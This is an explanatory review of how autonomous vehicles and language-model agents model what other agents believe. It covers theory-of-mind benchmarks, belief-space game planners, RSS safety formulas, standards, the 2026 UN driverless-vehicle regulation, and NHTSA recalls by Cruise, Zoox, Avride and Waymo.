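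Cuzzolin reports that most authors remain sceptical about theory of mind in language models. Much of the work behind this view tested models from before mid-2025, and Ackerman's results suggest that it no longer holds for questions about who has seen what in a short text. It is less clear whether these models use mechanisms specific to reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internals of two open-weight models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found components that track whether a representation has diverged from the current state of the world, and others that then retrieve the answer. Such a divergence need not involve a belief, since a photograph can also go out of date. The researchers leave open whether the models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

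For an engineer who only wants correct predictions, it may not matter that a model treats Sally much like an old photograph, unless the task requires judging more than what she missed, such as how confident she is or what she thinks Anne expects of her.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

A household robot that can report that its partner does not know which cabinet to use may still fail to tell the partner in time. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures both abilities on the same tasks. Teams of language-model agents, mostly two or three per team, work in a simulated house to open, move or place objects. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. At the end, each agent must answer questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

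To rule out failures caused by clumsy handling of objects, the researchers first gave every agent all the private information and kept only the tasks the agents could then complete.

The main result comes from a harder set of 150 tasks. None of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, but they answered an average of 45 per cent of the belief questions correctly. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the task result counts only success in all three runs, while the belief result is a single-run average. The table below uses single-run averages for both and leaves out three models with missing runs, because the researchers counted those runs as failures.

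| Model | Standard tasks completed (%) | Standard belief questions correct (%) | Hard tasks completed (%) | Hard belief questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| O3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

The gap between answering correctly and acting successfully remains large on the hard tasks. It disappears on average on the standard tasks, where both Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered correctly. The way the tasks were produced helps to explain the difference. An AI agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and 90 per cent of the examples for the hard set were tasks that current models had failed to complete, compared with 80 per cent for the standard set. This procedure selected for tasks that models fail to complete, regardless of whether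 they answer correctly. The results therefore show that models can state beliefs they do not use, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

The researchers examined 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent revealed the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to act in a room that the partner could not enter. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because the questions came at the end, when an agent might have learned something about its partner that it had not known when it needed to act.

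Even for software agents, the ground truth about beliefs is imperfect. Juneja and colleagues count an agent as knowing a fact if it has observed the fact or received a message about it. But language models can overlook part of a long text, just as a driver can look at something without noticing it, so a message in the log does not prove that the agent took it in. Researchers can at least rerun the agent from the same point without the message and see whether it acts differently, which they cannot do with a driver.

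### Vehicles that broadcast what they perceive

Connected vehicles could in principle provide similar logs on the road. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) describes vehicles that share true-or-false statements, called beliefs, such as "a pedestrian has been detected". If a car across the junction broadcasts that it has detected no pedestrian, the ego vehicle doesn't have to guess this from the car's movement.

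Such a message would be close to ground truth about what the other car's software treats as true, but it would not be ground truth about the pedestrian. Saidi and colleagues assume that perceptions can be wrong and that vehicles will sometimes contradict one another. They propose ranking vehicles by factors such as distance from the pedestrian and angle of view. Under one of their rules, a vehicle that has detected a pedestrian drops this belief if two better-placed vehicles report that nobody is there.

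Under this rule, a broadcast can go out of date almost at once. If the car sends its own detection and then revises its belief after receiving the others' messages, the ego vehicle has an accurate record of a belief the car no longer holds. To be useful as ground truth, the message would have to contain the conclusion the car's planner acts on and the time it was reached. The ego vehicle also can't tell from the message whether a car that reports no pedestrian looked and found none or has no view of that part of the road. And a list of detected objects does not include what the car expects the ego vehicle to do.

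Broadcasts would help least with cars that people drive, because a car's sensors may detect a cyclist whom the driver has not noticed. If the ego vehicle took the broadcast as evidence of what the driver knew, it would predict that she would wait when she might be about to turn across the cyclist's path.

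## How designers justify assuming that the model is accurate

A planner has to assume something about what road users believe, but researchers have few records of those beliefs, so designers tend to defend their models with arguments instead of measurements. Only one of the common arguments, that road users have learned to understand one another, is a reason to think a model is accurate. The others are reasons to use a model that may be inaccurate: a better one would take too long to compute, other people's behaviour stays within known limits, the vehicle can cope with the errors, or the vehicle's beliefs are good enough for its task.

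### A better model would take too long to compute

*Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) presents a planner for robots that share a space, sometimes have opposing interests, and cannot tell each other their plans. In one test, cars race on a track where they can locate themselves accurately only in some places. The planner represents a belief as a *Gaussian*, a bell curve over quantities such as a car's position and speed. It predicts how a rival will move and how sure the rival will be of its own position. A car could therefore plan to push its rival into an area where the rival will be less sure of its position.

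The planner assumes that every agent has a model of what the others want, how they move and what they can observe, which the researchers call common knowledge. It also assumes that any agent's belief about another agent is the same as the other agent's belief about itself. They call this a restriction to "first-order" beliefs, which would be second-order if the thinker's own belief were counted as a level.

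Designers exclude deeper nesting of beliefs because it quickly requires too much computation. For example, a Gaussian over two coordinates, a heading and a speed takes 14 numbers: four averages and ten for the spreads and correlations. A second Gaussian, over those 14 numbers, could represent uncertainty about which Gaussian another driver has in mind, and it takes 119 numbers. One more layer takes 7,259. If all agents share the same beliefs, the planner needs only the first 14 numbers for each car. Its computing time then grows in proportion to how far ahead it looks, whereas with many other methods for planning under uncertainty it grows exponentially.

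The second assumption keeps the most dangerous case at the side road out of the model, because it requires the waiting driver's belief about the ego vehicle to equal the ego vehicle's belief about itself. The ego vehicle knows its own position well, so in the model she knows it equally well, even if a van blocks her view. If the planner treated a cyclist as another agent, the model would assume she knew where he was too. The ego vehicle also cannot represent her as wrong about herself, for example as thinking that she has stopped behind the line when the front of her car is over it.

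Modeling many layers of belief takes a lot of computation, which is a good reason not to do it but is not evidence that everyone's beliefs match. Designers also have other options that require little computation. For example, Hamlet and Crane's model uses a single yes-or-no variable to record whether the other driver has noticed the ego vehicle, although their planner did not also have to solve a game.

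Schwarting and colleagues offer some evidence that the assumption is harmless. In the races, each car ran its own copy of the planner and kept its own beliefs, so one car's belief about its rival could differ from the rival's belief about itself. The full planner still won 44 per cent more races than a version without game theory and 34 per cent more than a version that did not plan with beliefs. But these mismatches came from noisy measurements. Every car knew it had a rival and roughly where the rival was, so the races did not test what happens when one driver is unaware of the other.

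Designers also point out that the planner constantly recomputes its plan, so it can adapt when another agent does something unexpected. This helps only if there is time to adapt. For example, a driver who has not seen the ego vehicle may pull out when the ego vehicle is already too close to stop.

### Everyone is playing the same game

Many game-theoretic planners, including this one, predict other agents by solving for a Nash equilibrium and taking each agent's part of the solution as the forecast of what it will do. The forecast will be right if three things are true:

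- all the agents see the same game, with the same players, options and goals;
- each agent chooses the best plan available to it;
- if the game has several equilibria, all the agents settle on the same one.

The third condition can fail even among perfectly informed drivers. Suppose two cars approach a gap wide enough for only one. Either car going first while the other waits is an equilibrium, because neither driver gains by changing her plan alone. If each driver works out the equilibrium in which she goes first, they collide.

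Conventions solve this problem well. When there is a priority sign, both drivers know which equilibrium to expect, and each knows that the other has learned the same rule. But a convention helps only if the drivers also agree on the facts it applies to. A driver behind a parked van knows that she has to give way to traffic on the main road, but doesn't know that there is any. The ego vehicle is not a player in her game, so the first condition fails even though she accepts every rule. Hypergame models deal with such cases by letting each agent play a different game.

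Learning can also make agents' expectations of each other more accurate. A commuter who uses the same junction every morning learns how long other drivers there will wait and how small a gap they will accept. She rarely meets the same driver twice, so she learns how people usually behave. That may be enough for an equilibrium in which most drivers do what the others expect, but it gives her little basis for judging whether a particular driver has looked in her direction.

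Experience also corrects only the expectations it tests. If a driver always gives way to buses, she never finds out which buses would have given way to her, and she can keep a false belief about them for years. In what game theorists call a *self-confirming equilibrium*, everyone's beliefs fit what they see, but some of those beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. An autonomous vehicle that pulls out where people normally wait may therefore meet reactions not seen in ordinary traffic.

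Designers sometimes use inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind the driver model in the motorway test described earlier, to learn the goals in a game from recorded driving. This improves the planner's model of people but not people's model of the planner, and an equilibrium requires both to be accurate. When either side is wrong about the other's goals, the two can deadlock, as happened in Khan and colleagues' simulated lane changes.

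The premise that all agents understand the game in the same way is most believable in motor racing, the example Schwarting and colleagues use to explain their first assumption. Racing drivers know that they are in a race and that their rivals have similar cars, want to win without crashing, and see less well in the dark. Drivers in ordinary traffic have different vehicles, goals and attitudes to risk, and some have not noticed the other drivers.

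### Other road users will behave reasonably

An engineer can assume limits on what another driver might do and make the vehicle safe for everything within them, without working out what the driver believes. Rakow (2023) gives a general argument for this approach in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. She argues that safety-critical systems usually rely on cautious approximations. She expects beliefs about beliefs to matter instead for functions that entertain people or make them comfortable, because these have to take a user's state of mind into account.

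The best-known version for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the company Mobileye published in 2017. It turns common rules of careful driving into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear driver's response time. The formula allows for the worst case within its limits, in which the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a$ until its driver responds and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

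The formula doesn't depend on why the front driver brakes. The distance is the same whether she saw a child or mistook a shadow for one. If the ego vehicle is the rear car, $\rho$ is its own response time, which engineers can measure, so in this case RSS almost completely avoids having to model what other people believe.

It works less well when a person is driving the rear car, for example when the ego vehicle is about to move into the lane in front of her. The response time then has to include the time she takes to notice the ego vehicle, understand what it is doing and move her foot. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared. The safe distance is 56.5 metres with a response time of one second and 91 metres with two seconds. If she is reading a message and looks up after four seconds, neither distance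 is enough in the worst case.

A limit on drivers' response time depends on an assumption about how attentive they are. If drivers notice at the rate Hamlet and Crane assumed, more than a third of those with a clear view would exceed a two-second limit.

RSS also includes right of way. The ego vehicle may continue as long as a driver who has to yield can still stop in time with normal braking. The driver waiting at the side road meets this condition, whether or not she has seen the ego vehicle. Once she has moved too far to stop, the ego vehicle must brake if it can. Under RSS, right of way is also "given, not taken" and vehicles should take care where visibility is limited, so a designer can make the ego vehicle slow down near the van. There are no collisions if everybody follows the rules, but if somebody breaks them, RSS guarantees only that a vehicle which followed them did not cause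 the collision.

Engineers could choose limits wide enough to include every driver who has not looked. But the ego vehicle would then have to be ready to stop at every side road where a car was waiting, which would make it slow and encourage other drivers to pull out. If engineers choose narrower limits, some drivers will exceed them. To decide whether that risk is acceptable, engineers have to estimate how often drivers at side roads are unaware of approaching traffic, so the limits still depend on an assumption about what other drivers believe.

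Two standards from 2022 help engineers choose such limits, but neither specifies the numbers. IEEE 2846, from a professional body for electrical engineers, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users in common situations. These include how hard another vehicle might brake, how fast it might drift sideways and how long its driver might take to respond. The standard requires assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, but the people applying it choose the values.

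ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a planner works as designed but assumes that the waiting driver has seen the vehicle. Under the standard, engineers have to look for such weaknesses and for the conditions that trigger them, such as the parked van in this example. They then have to reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Unlike RSS, the standard does not supply a formula for safe behaviour.

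### What the UN regulation requires

Manufacturers could try to use arguments of this kind to satisfy new international rules. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in late June 2026. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries voted separately on two identical sets of rules because they belong to two different international agreements. Under the older agreement, from 1958, manufacturers in one member country will be able to sell autonomous vehicles in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not members of that agreement and voted under the other one.

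The version for the 1958 agreement was still pending in early December 2026. A United Nations notice (2026) records that the Secretary-General received this version, draft Regulation No. 185, on 28 July. It will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notice. François Guichard, a UN official who worked on the rules, expects them to enter into force in January 2027. The other version, a global technical regulation, takes effect through each country's own law. China's representative, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), told a January meeting about a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

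Both versions require a *safety case* showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a safety case as a set of claims with supporting arguments and evidence. The rules do not set a single performance measure, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* says the system has to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

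The safety case has to cover the whole driving task, which includes responding to other road users. A manufacturer whose planner relies on a belief model would therefore have to explain why relying on it is safe. It could present recordings of drivers' attention or argue that the vehicle stays safe whatever other drivers believe. It is less clear how much evidence an authority will want. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules, was still a draft when it was due before the working party in September.

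The European Transport Safety Council noticed a drawback of relying on arguments instead of fixed tests. In comments on an EU draft, it objected that the draft required vehicles to anticipate what others would do but included no way to verify that they did. The UN rules could partly make up for this once vehicles are on the road. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must monitor performance in service and that vehicles must store driving data. If those data include the vehicle's forecasts, an investigator could count how often drivers pulled out when the vehicle expected them to wait, but could not tell from the data how many of those drivers had seen the vehicle.

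### The model is good enough for its controller

Siebinga and colleagues' simulated drivers matched people's lane changes in only 40 per cent of cases, but the researchers consider an inaccurate driver model "good enough" for a controller that can operate safely despite the errors. Designers first have to define the largest acceptable difference between the model's predictions and what people do. They need a separate limit for each controller, because controllers, traffic situations and manoeuvres differ. The researchers suggest that designers could set a limit by showing that the controller still behaves safely and acceptably when its predictions are wrong by that amount.

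A designer who uses this argument needs to show that the controller is safe for every error up to the limit and that real errors stay below the limit. The suggested evaluation addresses only the first requirement. The second still requires comparing the model with recordings of people, as the researchers recommend. The researchers also want designers to report the size of the error even if the controller tolerates it, because somebody may later use the model in another controller or extend the original one.

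Designers must also choose which errors to test. If they add random errors of up to two metres to another car's predicted position, most will be harmless, and the controller may pass without encountering the harmful ones. Searching for the error within that limit that causes the most trouble is a much harder test. Both tests need something to stand in for the human driver and react to the controller. If that is another driver model that nobody has validated, the evaluation may miss the same human behaviour that the controller's own model misses.

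No single time limit for recognising a mistake and starting to brake will suit the whole approach to a junction. Suppose the ego vehicle predicts that the driver at the side road will wait, but she pulls out. At 30 mph the vehicle covers 13.4 metres per second and needs about 18 metres to stop once it brakes. If it is 40 metres away when she starts to move, it has about 1.6 seconds to recognise the mistake and start braking. At 20 metres it has about a tenth of a second.

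Errors about a driver's beliefs are especially hard to bound because they can change which manoeuvre the model predicts. A small error in her preferred speed shifts her predicted position slightly, but a mistake about whether she has seen the ego vehicle can lead the model to predict that she will wait when she actually pulls out. If the controller is safe even when she does the opposite of what the model predicts, it doesn't need the belief model for safety, though it may still use it for a smoother drive. Otherwise, the designer has to show that the model is rarely wrong about whether she will pull out.

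The argument works better when the ego vehicle still has time to correct its mistake. Forty metres from the junction, it can keep its speed on the assumption that the other driver has seen it, as long as it watches her car and can brake if she moves. Closer to the junction, it has to slow down or have better evidence that she will wait. To calculate where that change should happen, the designer has to assume limits, of the kind RSS uses, on how fast she might accelerate and how quickly the ego vehicle would notice.

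### The beliefs are sufficient for the goals

A belief can be false without doing any harm. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) and Rakow's later paper on relevance develop a formal way to check whether an autonomous system's beliefs are sufficient for what it has to do. *Doxastic* means relating to belief, and here the beliefs are the system's own, about the road. The engineer starts with a *design-time world*, a simplified model of the situations the vehicle has to handle, and the check treats this model as the truth. The engineer also specifies the vehicle's goals in order of priority, what it can observe, which beliefs it can form, and a *knowledge base* of statements it treats as true.

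Trusted statements may come from engineers or from a source such as a traffic control system. Rakow gives "If A promises to give way, I can rely on it" as an example. A rule called the *belief formation* combines these statements with everything the vehicle has observed so far to produce a set of possible worlds, each with a past, a present and possible futures. The belief formation is *knowledge-consistent* if every belief it produces agrees with the trusted statements. The vehicle then takes the action that looks best in all the worlds it considers possible.

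In her example, the road is a grid of tiles. The ego vehicle starts on tile 1 of its lane. Its goal is to turn left at tile 2, across the lane of an oncoming car that starts on tile 4. A slow car moves one tile per step. A fast car moves two tiles on its first step and one per step after that. After the first step, the ego vehicle is on tile 2, and the other car is on tile 3 of its own lane if it is slow or tile 2 if it is fast. If the ego vehicle turns on the next step, it collides with a slow car moving onto the same tile but passes safely behind a fast one. It should therefore turn if the other car is fast and drive straight on if the other car is slow.

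The ego vehicle cannot observe the other car's speed, and its distance sensor is broken. It sees only the car's colour, and it assumes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, which is true in this world. But its colour sensor swaps red and blue when the other car is two or more tiles away, so at first it believes that a slow car is fast, or the reverse. After one step the cars are close enough for the sensor to work. The false belief does no harm because the ego vehicle corrects it just before it has to decide.

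Rakow's later paper changes the example so that the sensor always swaps the colours, while the ego vehicle still treats its readings as correct. The vehicle's reasoning is as sound as before, but it now makes the wrong choice every time. The table compares four versions of the example.

| | A fast red car approaches | A slow blue car approaches |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor swaps colours only at a distance | The ego vehicle turns safely | It drives straight on safely |
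| The sensor always swaps colours, and the ego vehicle trusts it | It drives straight on and misses a safe turn | It turns and collides |
| The sensor always swaps colours, and an engineer has reversed the ego vehicle's actions to compensate | It turns safely | It drives straight on safely |
| The sensor always swaps colours, and the ego vehicle also wrongly believes that red cars are slow and blue cars are fast | It turns safely | It drives straight on safely |

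In the third version, the ego vehicle succeeds by doing what it believes to be wrong. Rakow calls such a system automatic rather than autonomous, because it follows a rule instead of acting on its beliefs. She warns that such rules may fail in situations the engineer did not foresee. In the last version, which is similar in structure to one of her examples, the ego vehicle is wrong about both the colour and what it means, but it succeeds because the two false beliefs cancel out.

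Rakow deliberately allows a car to hold false beliefs, as long as they lead it to its goals. Rakow proves that a computer can decide whether a suitable way of forming beliefs exists, and can construct one if it does. The procedure works out which actions each possible belief would justify, and removes from the design-time world any action not supported by a belief consistent with the car's knowledge. It then searches what remains for a way to reach the goals whatever the other car does. A designer may even prefer coarse beliefs, because they save memory and computing power. But the method can require an extremely large amount of computation, and Rakow intends it for simple models early in a design.

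A knowledge-consistent belief can therefore be false, since it only has to agree with what the system trusts. The second part of the check can expose a false trusted statement if the engineer's design-time world is accurate, because the vehicle will fail to reach its goals there. But the vehicle will pass if the knowledge base and the design-time world contain the same mistake. For example, an engineer who believes that drivers at side roads always look before pulling out might well put that belief in both. The proof would still be valid, but only for roads where those drivers always look.

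False knowledge can also lead engineers to remove a sensor the vehicle needs. The later paper defines a set of knowledge, observations and possible beliefs as relevant, roughly, if the system succeeds with it and would fail with less. In one example, a vehicle can work out its average acceleration from its speed and a clock, or from its position and a clock, but its position readings are unreliable in rain. If its knowledge includes the statement "it will not rain", either pair is sufficient, so an engineer could save money by leaving out the speed sensor. If it then rains, the vehicle has to rely on its position readings and may get its acceleration wrong, which the speed sensor would have prevented.

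Information from other vehicles carries the same risk. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that needs to change lanes to get around an obstacle while another car approaches from behind. The first car's radar indicates that the other car is fast, but its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, indicates that it is slow. The first car could safely stay in its lane in either case, but it prefers to move out ahead if the other car is slow, so it has to decide which reading to believe. The other car reports that it is fast, and the first car trusts this report more than its own sensors. It therefore rules out the possibility that the other car is slow and plans to pull out after that car has passed.

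Damm and colleagues note that a plan that succeeds in every world a car considers possible may still fail in the real one. Here a false report would at worst have made the car wait too long. But if a fast car had wrongly reported that it was slow, the first car would have trusted that report too and pulled out in front of it.

Neither of Rakow's papers tests whether a vehicle needs to know what other drivers believe. The later one excludes beliefs about beliefs from the start, partly because they would make the model more complex. Her definition of relevance suggests that the answer depends on the vehicle's goals. She points out that the exact number of pedestrians at a crossing doesn't matter to a car that only has to brake for them, but does matter if the car is also trying to save time and could take another route. Similarly, a vehicle that only has to avoid collisions can slow down at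 every side road without knowing what the waiting driver has seen, but one that also has to keep up with traffic may need that information.

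## Crashes and recalls in which another driver was misread

Some reports to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describe vehicles that did not cope with wrong predictions about other road users, although designers sometimes argue that a vehicle can. A manufacturer must file these reports when it decides that its vehicles have a safety defect. In autonomous vehicles the defect is often in the software, and the "recall" may be an update that the company has already installed on its own fleet.

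Three recalls between 2022 and 2025 involved software misjudging another driver, and one in 2026 may have too. Software can be wrong about what a driver intends or what that driver expects the vehicle it controls to do. It can also make a reasonable forecast but rely on it too heavily.

### A speeding car in a turning lane

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a crash on 3 June 2022 involving a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The car began an unprotected left turn, with no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and vehicles turning right. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the *reflexive planner* braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other car then left the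 turning lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

The software reasonably predicted a right turn, because the other car was in a right-turn lane. According to the police report, that car's driver was mostly at fault, for using the lane at an unreasonable speed. But the speed was also evidence against a turn. On a curve with a radius of 12 metres, a plausible figure for a city street corner, a car travelling at 40 mph would need a sideways acceleration of nearly three times gravity, and ordinary tyres on a dry road can provide about a third of that. The driver would have had to brake hard before turning, so the predicted probability of a turn should have fallen the longer the car kept its speed. Cruise does not report how far away the car was or whether it was slowing, so it is hard to judge how much warning there was.

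The error is best described as a mistake about intent, since the software predicted that the driver would turn and the driver went straight on. But Cruise also calls the move a "sudden change of direction", which has two possible explanations. The driver may have planned all along to use the turning lane to pass slower traffic, or may have meant to turn right and then swerved to avoid the Cruise car stopped in the junction. In the second case, the software was right about the driver's intent when it made the prediction, and its own braking then helped to change that intent.

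Cruise argues that its software had to choose between two risks and chose the one less likely to cause a serious collision. Stopping made sense if the other car was going to turn, but it left the rear of the Cruise car in the path of anything going straight. The choice therefore depended heavily on predicting whether the other car would turn.

After the crash, Cruise stopped its whole fleet from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where the cars drove. On 6 July it installed new software on all 80 affected vehicles, then gradually reintroduced the turns. The company said the update improved prediction "in various ways" and determined that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. That is evidence about one event whose outcome the engineers already knew, so it does not show how the software would handle the next driver who misuses a lane.

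According to Cruise, this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. A rate based on one event is very imprecise, and if such crashes are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 4.9 million turns to one in 22,000. Most of those turns probably involved no speeding car in a turning lane, so they did not test the prediction that failed. The figure also covers all driverless turns before the update, and Cruise does not say how many used the recalled software.

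### A car that crept out and stopped

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, a self-driving company owned by Amazon, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. The crash injured nobody. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) traces it to a fault that appears above 40 mph, when another vehicle edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The software may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle will continue into the lane, plan a path based on that prediction, and be unable to respond in time when the vehicle stays where it is.

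Assuming that every creeping driver will pull out is not enough to make a planner safe. In the side-road examples, the worst this assumption caused directly was unnecessary braking, but the Las Vegas crash shows that it can also be dangerous. Zoox does not describe the path its software planned, but the software may have planned to swerve towards the space that the other car would leave as it crossed. If the other car stopped, that space would still be occupied.

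Creeping is also weak evidence that a driver has not seen the ego vehicle, because drivers who have seen it may creep too. A system that underestimated how often such drivers edge forward and then wait would make the kind of mistake Zoox reported. But Zoox does not say whether its software estimated what the driver had seen. A program that had only learned from recorded traffic that creeping cars usually keep going could have failed in the same way.

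Zoox attributes the crash to excessive confidence, but one crash cannot establish that the software was overconfident. If well-calibrated software gives a probability of 0.95 that a car will pull out, about one such car in 20 should stop instead. The probability may have been correct, and the planner may have been wrong to ignore the remaining 5 per cent. Zoox based its diagnosis on simulation and analysis, but its filing contains neither the probabilities nor the results.

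The company doesn't explain the 40 mph threshold either. Stopping distance is one likely reason, because it grows with the square of speed. At the braking rate Hamlet and Crane assumed, a car needs 41 metres to stop from 45 mph, more than twice as far as from 30 mph. At 45 mph, it also travels 10 metres for every half-second it takes to correct a wrong forecast.

Zoox first paused all its driverless vehicles. Two days after the crash, it resumed service except on routes with speeds above 40 mph, a threshold it had confirmed in simulation. A slower vehicle has more time to recover from a bad prediction, so this temporary measure did not require better predictions. By 17 April the company had installed new software on all affected vehicles operating on public roads. The recall covered 270 vehicles, including test vehicles with a driver on board. Zoox describes the permanent remedy only as a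 software update that addresses the problem. The update may have made the predictions less confident, made the planner less dependent on them, or both.

### Lane changes made "with high confidence"

In August 2026, Avride, which offers some of its autonomous cars through Uber, recalled 223 vehicles. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the software could steer a car into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle already there or leaving it enough room. The company describes the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence".

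That resembles Zoox's wording, but the confidence here concerns the car's own manoeuvre. Avride does not report what its software predicted about the driver in the next lane. The software may have predicted that the driver would make room, underestimated the other vehicle's speed or failed to detect the vehicle. Only the first would be a mistake about how another person would respond to the Avride car.

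Other records make the first explanation plausible for some crashes. Avride told NHTSA that in a Dallas crash in December 2025, its car began to change lanes and a heavy truck in the other lane carried straight on. Avride's software may have predicted that the truck would give way, as Google's software did with a bus in 2016. In a crash in Austin two months later, an Avride car pulled up beside an SUV as a traffic light turned green, and the SUV turned left across the lanes without signalling, according to Avride's report to NHTSA. Even a good model of drivers' intentions might have failed to predict that turn.

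NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) records that the agency opened an investigation in May after 16 crashes, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. An Avride employee was in the driver's seat each time. The agency watched videos of all the crashes and suggested that they might show "inappropriate assertiveness", which would fit a car that expects other drivers to let it in. But some of the cars hit stationary objects, so misreading other drivers can't explain every crash.

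The remedy doesn't show what the original mistake was. Avride restricted sideways movements and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. Both changes could help whatever the mistake was, although the second works only if the software can tell that a conflict is coming. Avride had finished installing these updates by 27 April, before NHTSA opened its investigation, but its safety team did not conclude that they had fixed the problem until August, after reviewing the crashes together. The case is a possible example of overconfidence about other drivers, and much weaker evidence than the Zoox crash. Zoox's 2026 recall is not an example, because *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns software that might not detect heavy smoke.

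### A school bus that was not waiting to go

When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers generally have to stop and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and pulls in the arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove past too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an unusually detailed explanation. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of *priority vehicles*, which include public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no such behaviour until a new software version, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the system predicted "the intended behavior of other agents". The error then developed as follows:

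1. The Waymo vehicle yielded to the school bus.
2. Using the new predictions, the software judged that the vehicle might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. To stop impeding it, the Waymo vehicle drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

Of the four cases, this is the closest to a mistake about what another person expects. A bus driver who puts out the stop arm expects the surrounding traffic to wait. Software that represented this second-order belief would have had strong reason to conclude that a waiting car was doing what the bus driver wanted. However, Waymo refers only to intended behaviour in its explanation. The software may have predicted that the bus was about to pull away, which would be a mistake about intent.

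A vehicle can also behave correctly here by following the bus's signals, without modeling the driver's mind. Waymo's remedy relies on this. The updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. If the rule works, the vehicle will stay stopped even when it misjudges what the bus is about to do.

The case also shows a weakness in arguing that a prediction model is good enough because its controller tolerates its errors. The rule about priority vehicles had apparently worked with Waymo's old prediction method, but it began to produce illegal driving when Waymo changed the method. Designers therefore have to test whether a controller tolerates the errors of each new predictor, even one that is more accurate on average.

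Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

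The passings continued, and Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 in the autumn of 2025, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. In one, a student was still in the road. Those five do not prove that the remedy failed, because its rollout began on 5 November and took almost two weeks.

A later incident happened when every affected vehicle already had the new software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus and sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.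 Five other vehicles passed the bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo.

This passing had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The vehicle stopped and requested help, and a human assistant gave it false information. The findings do not establish whether the assistant misread the scene or gave the wrong answer by mistake. Damm and colleagues' lane-changing car also risks acting on false information when it relies on another car's report.

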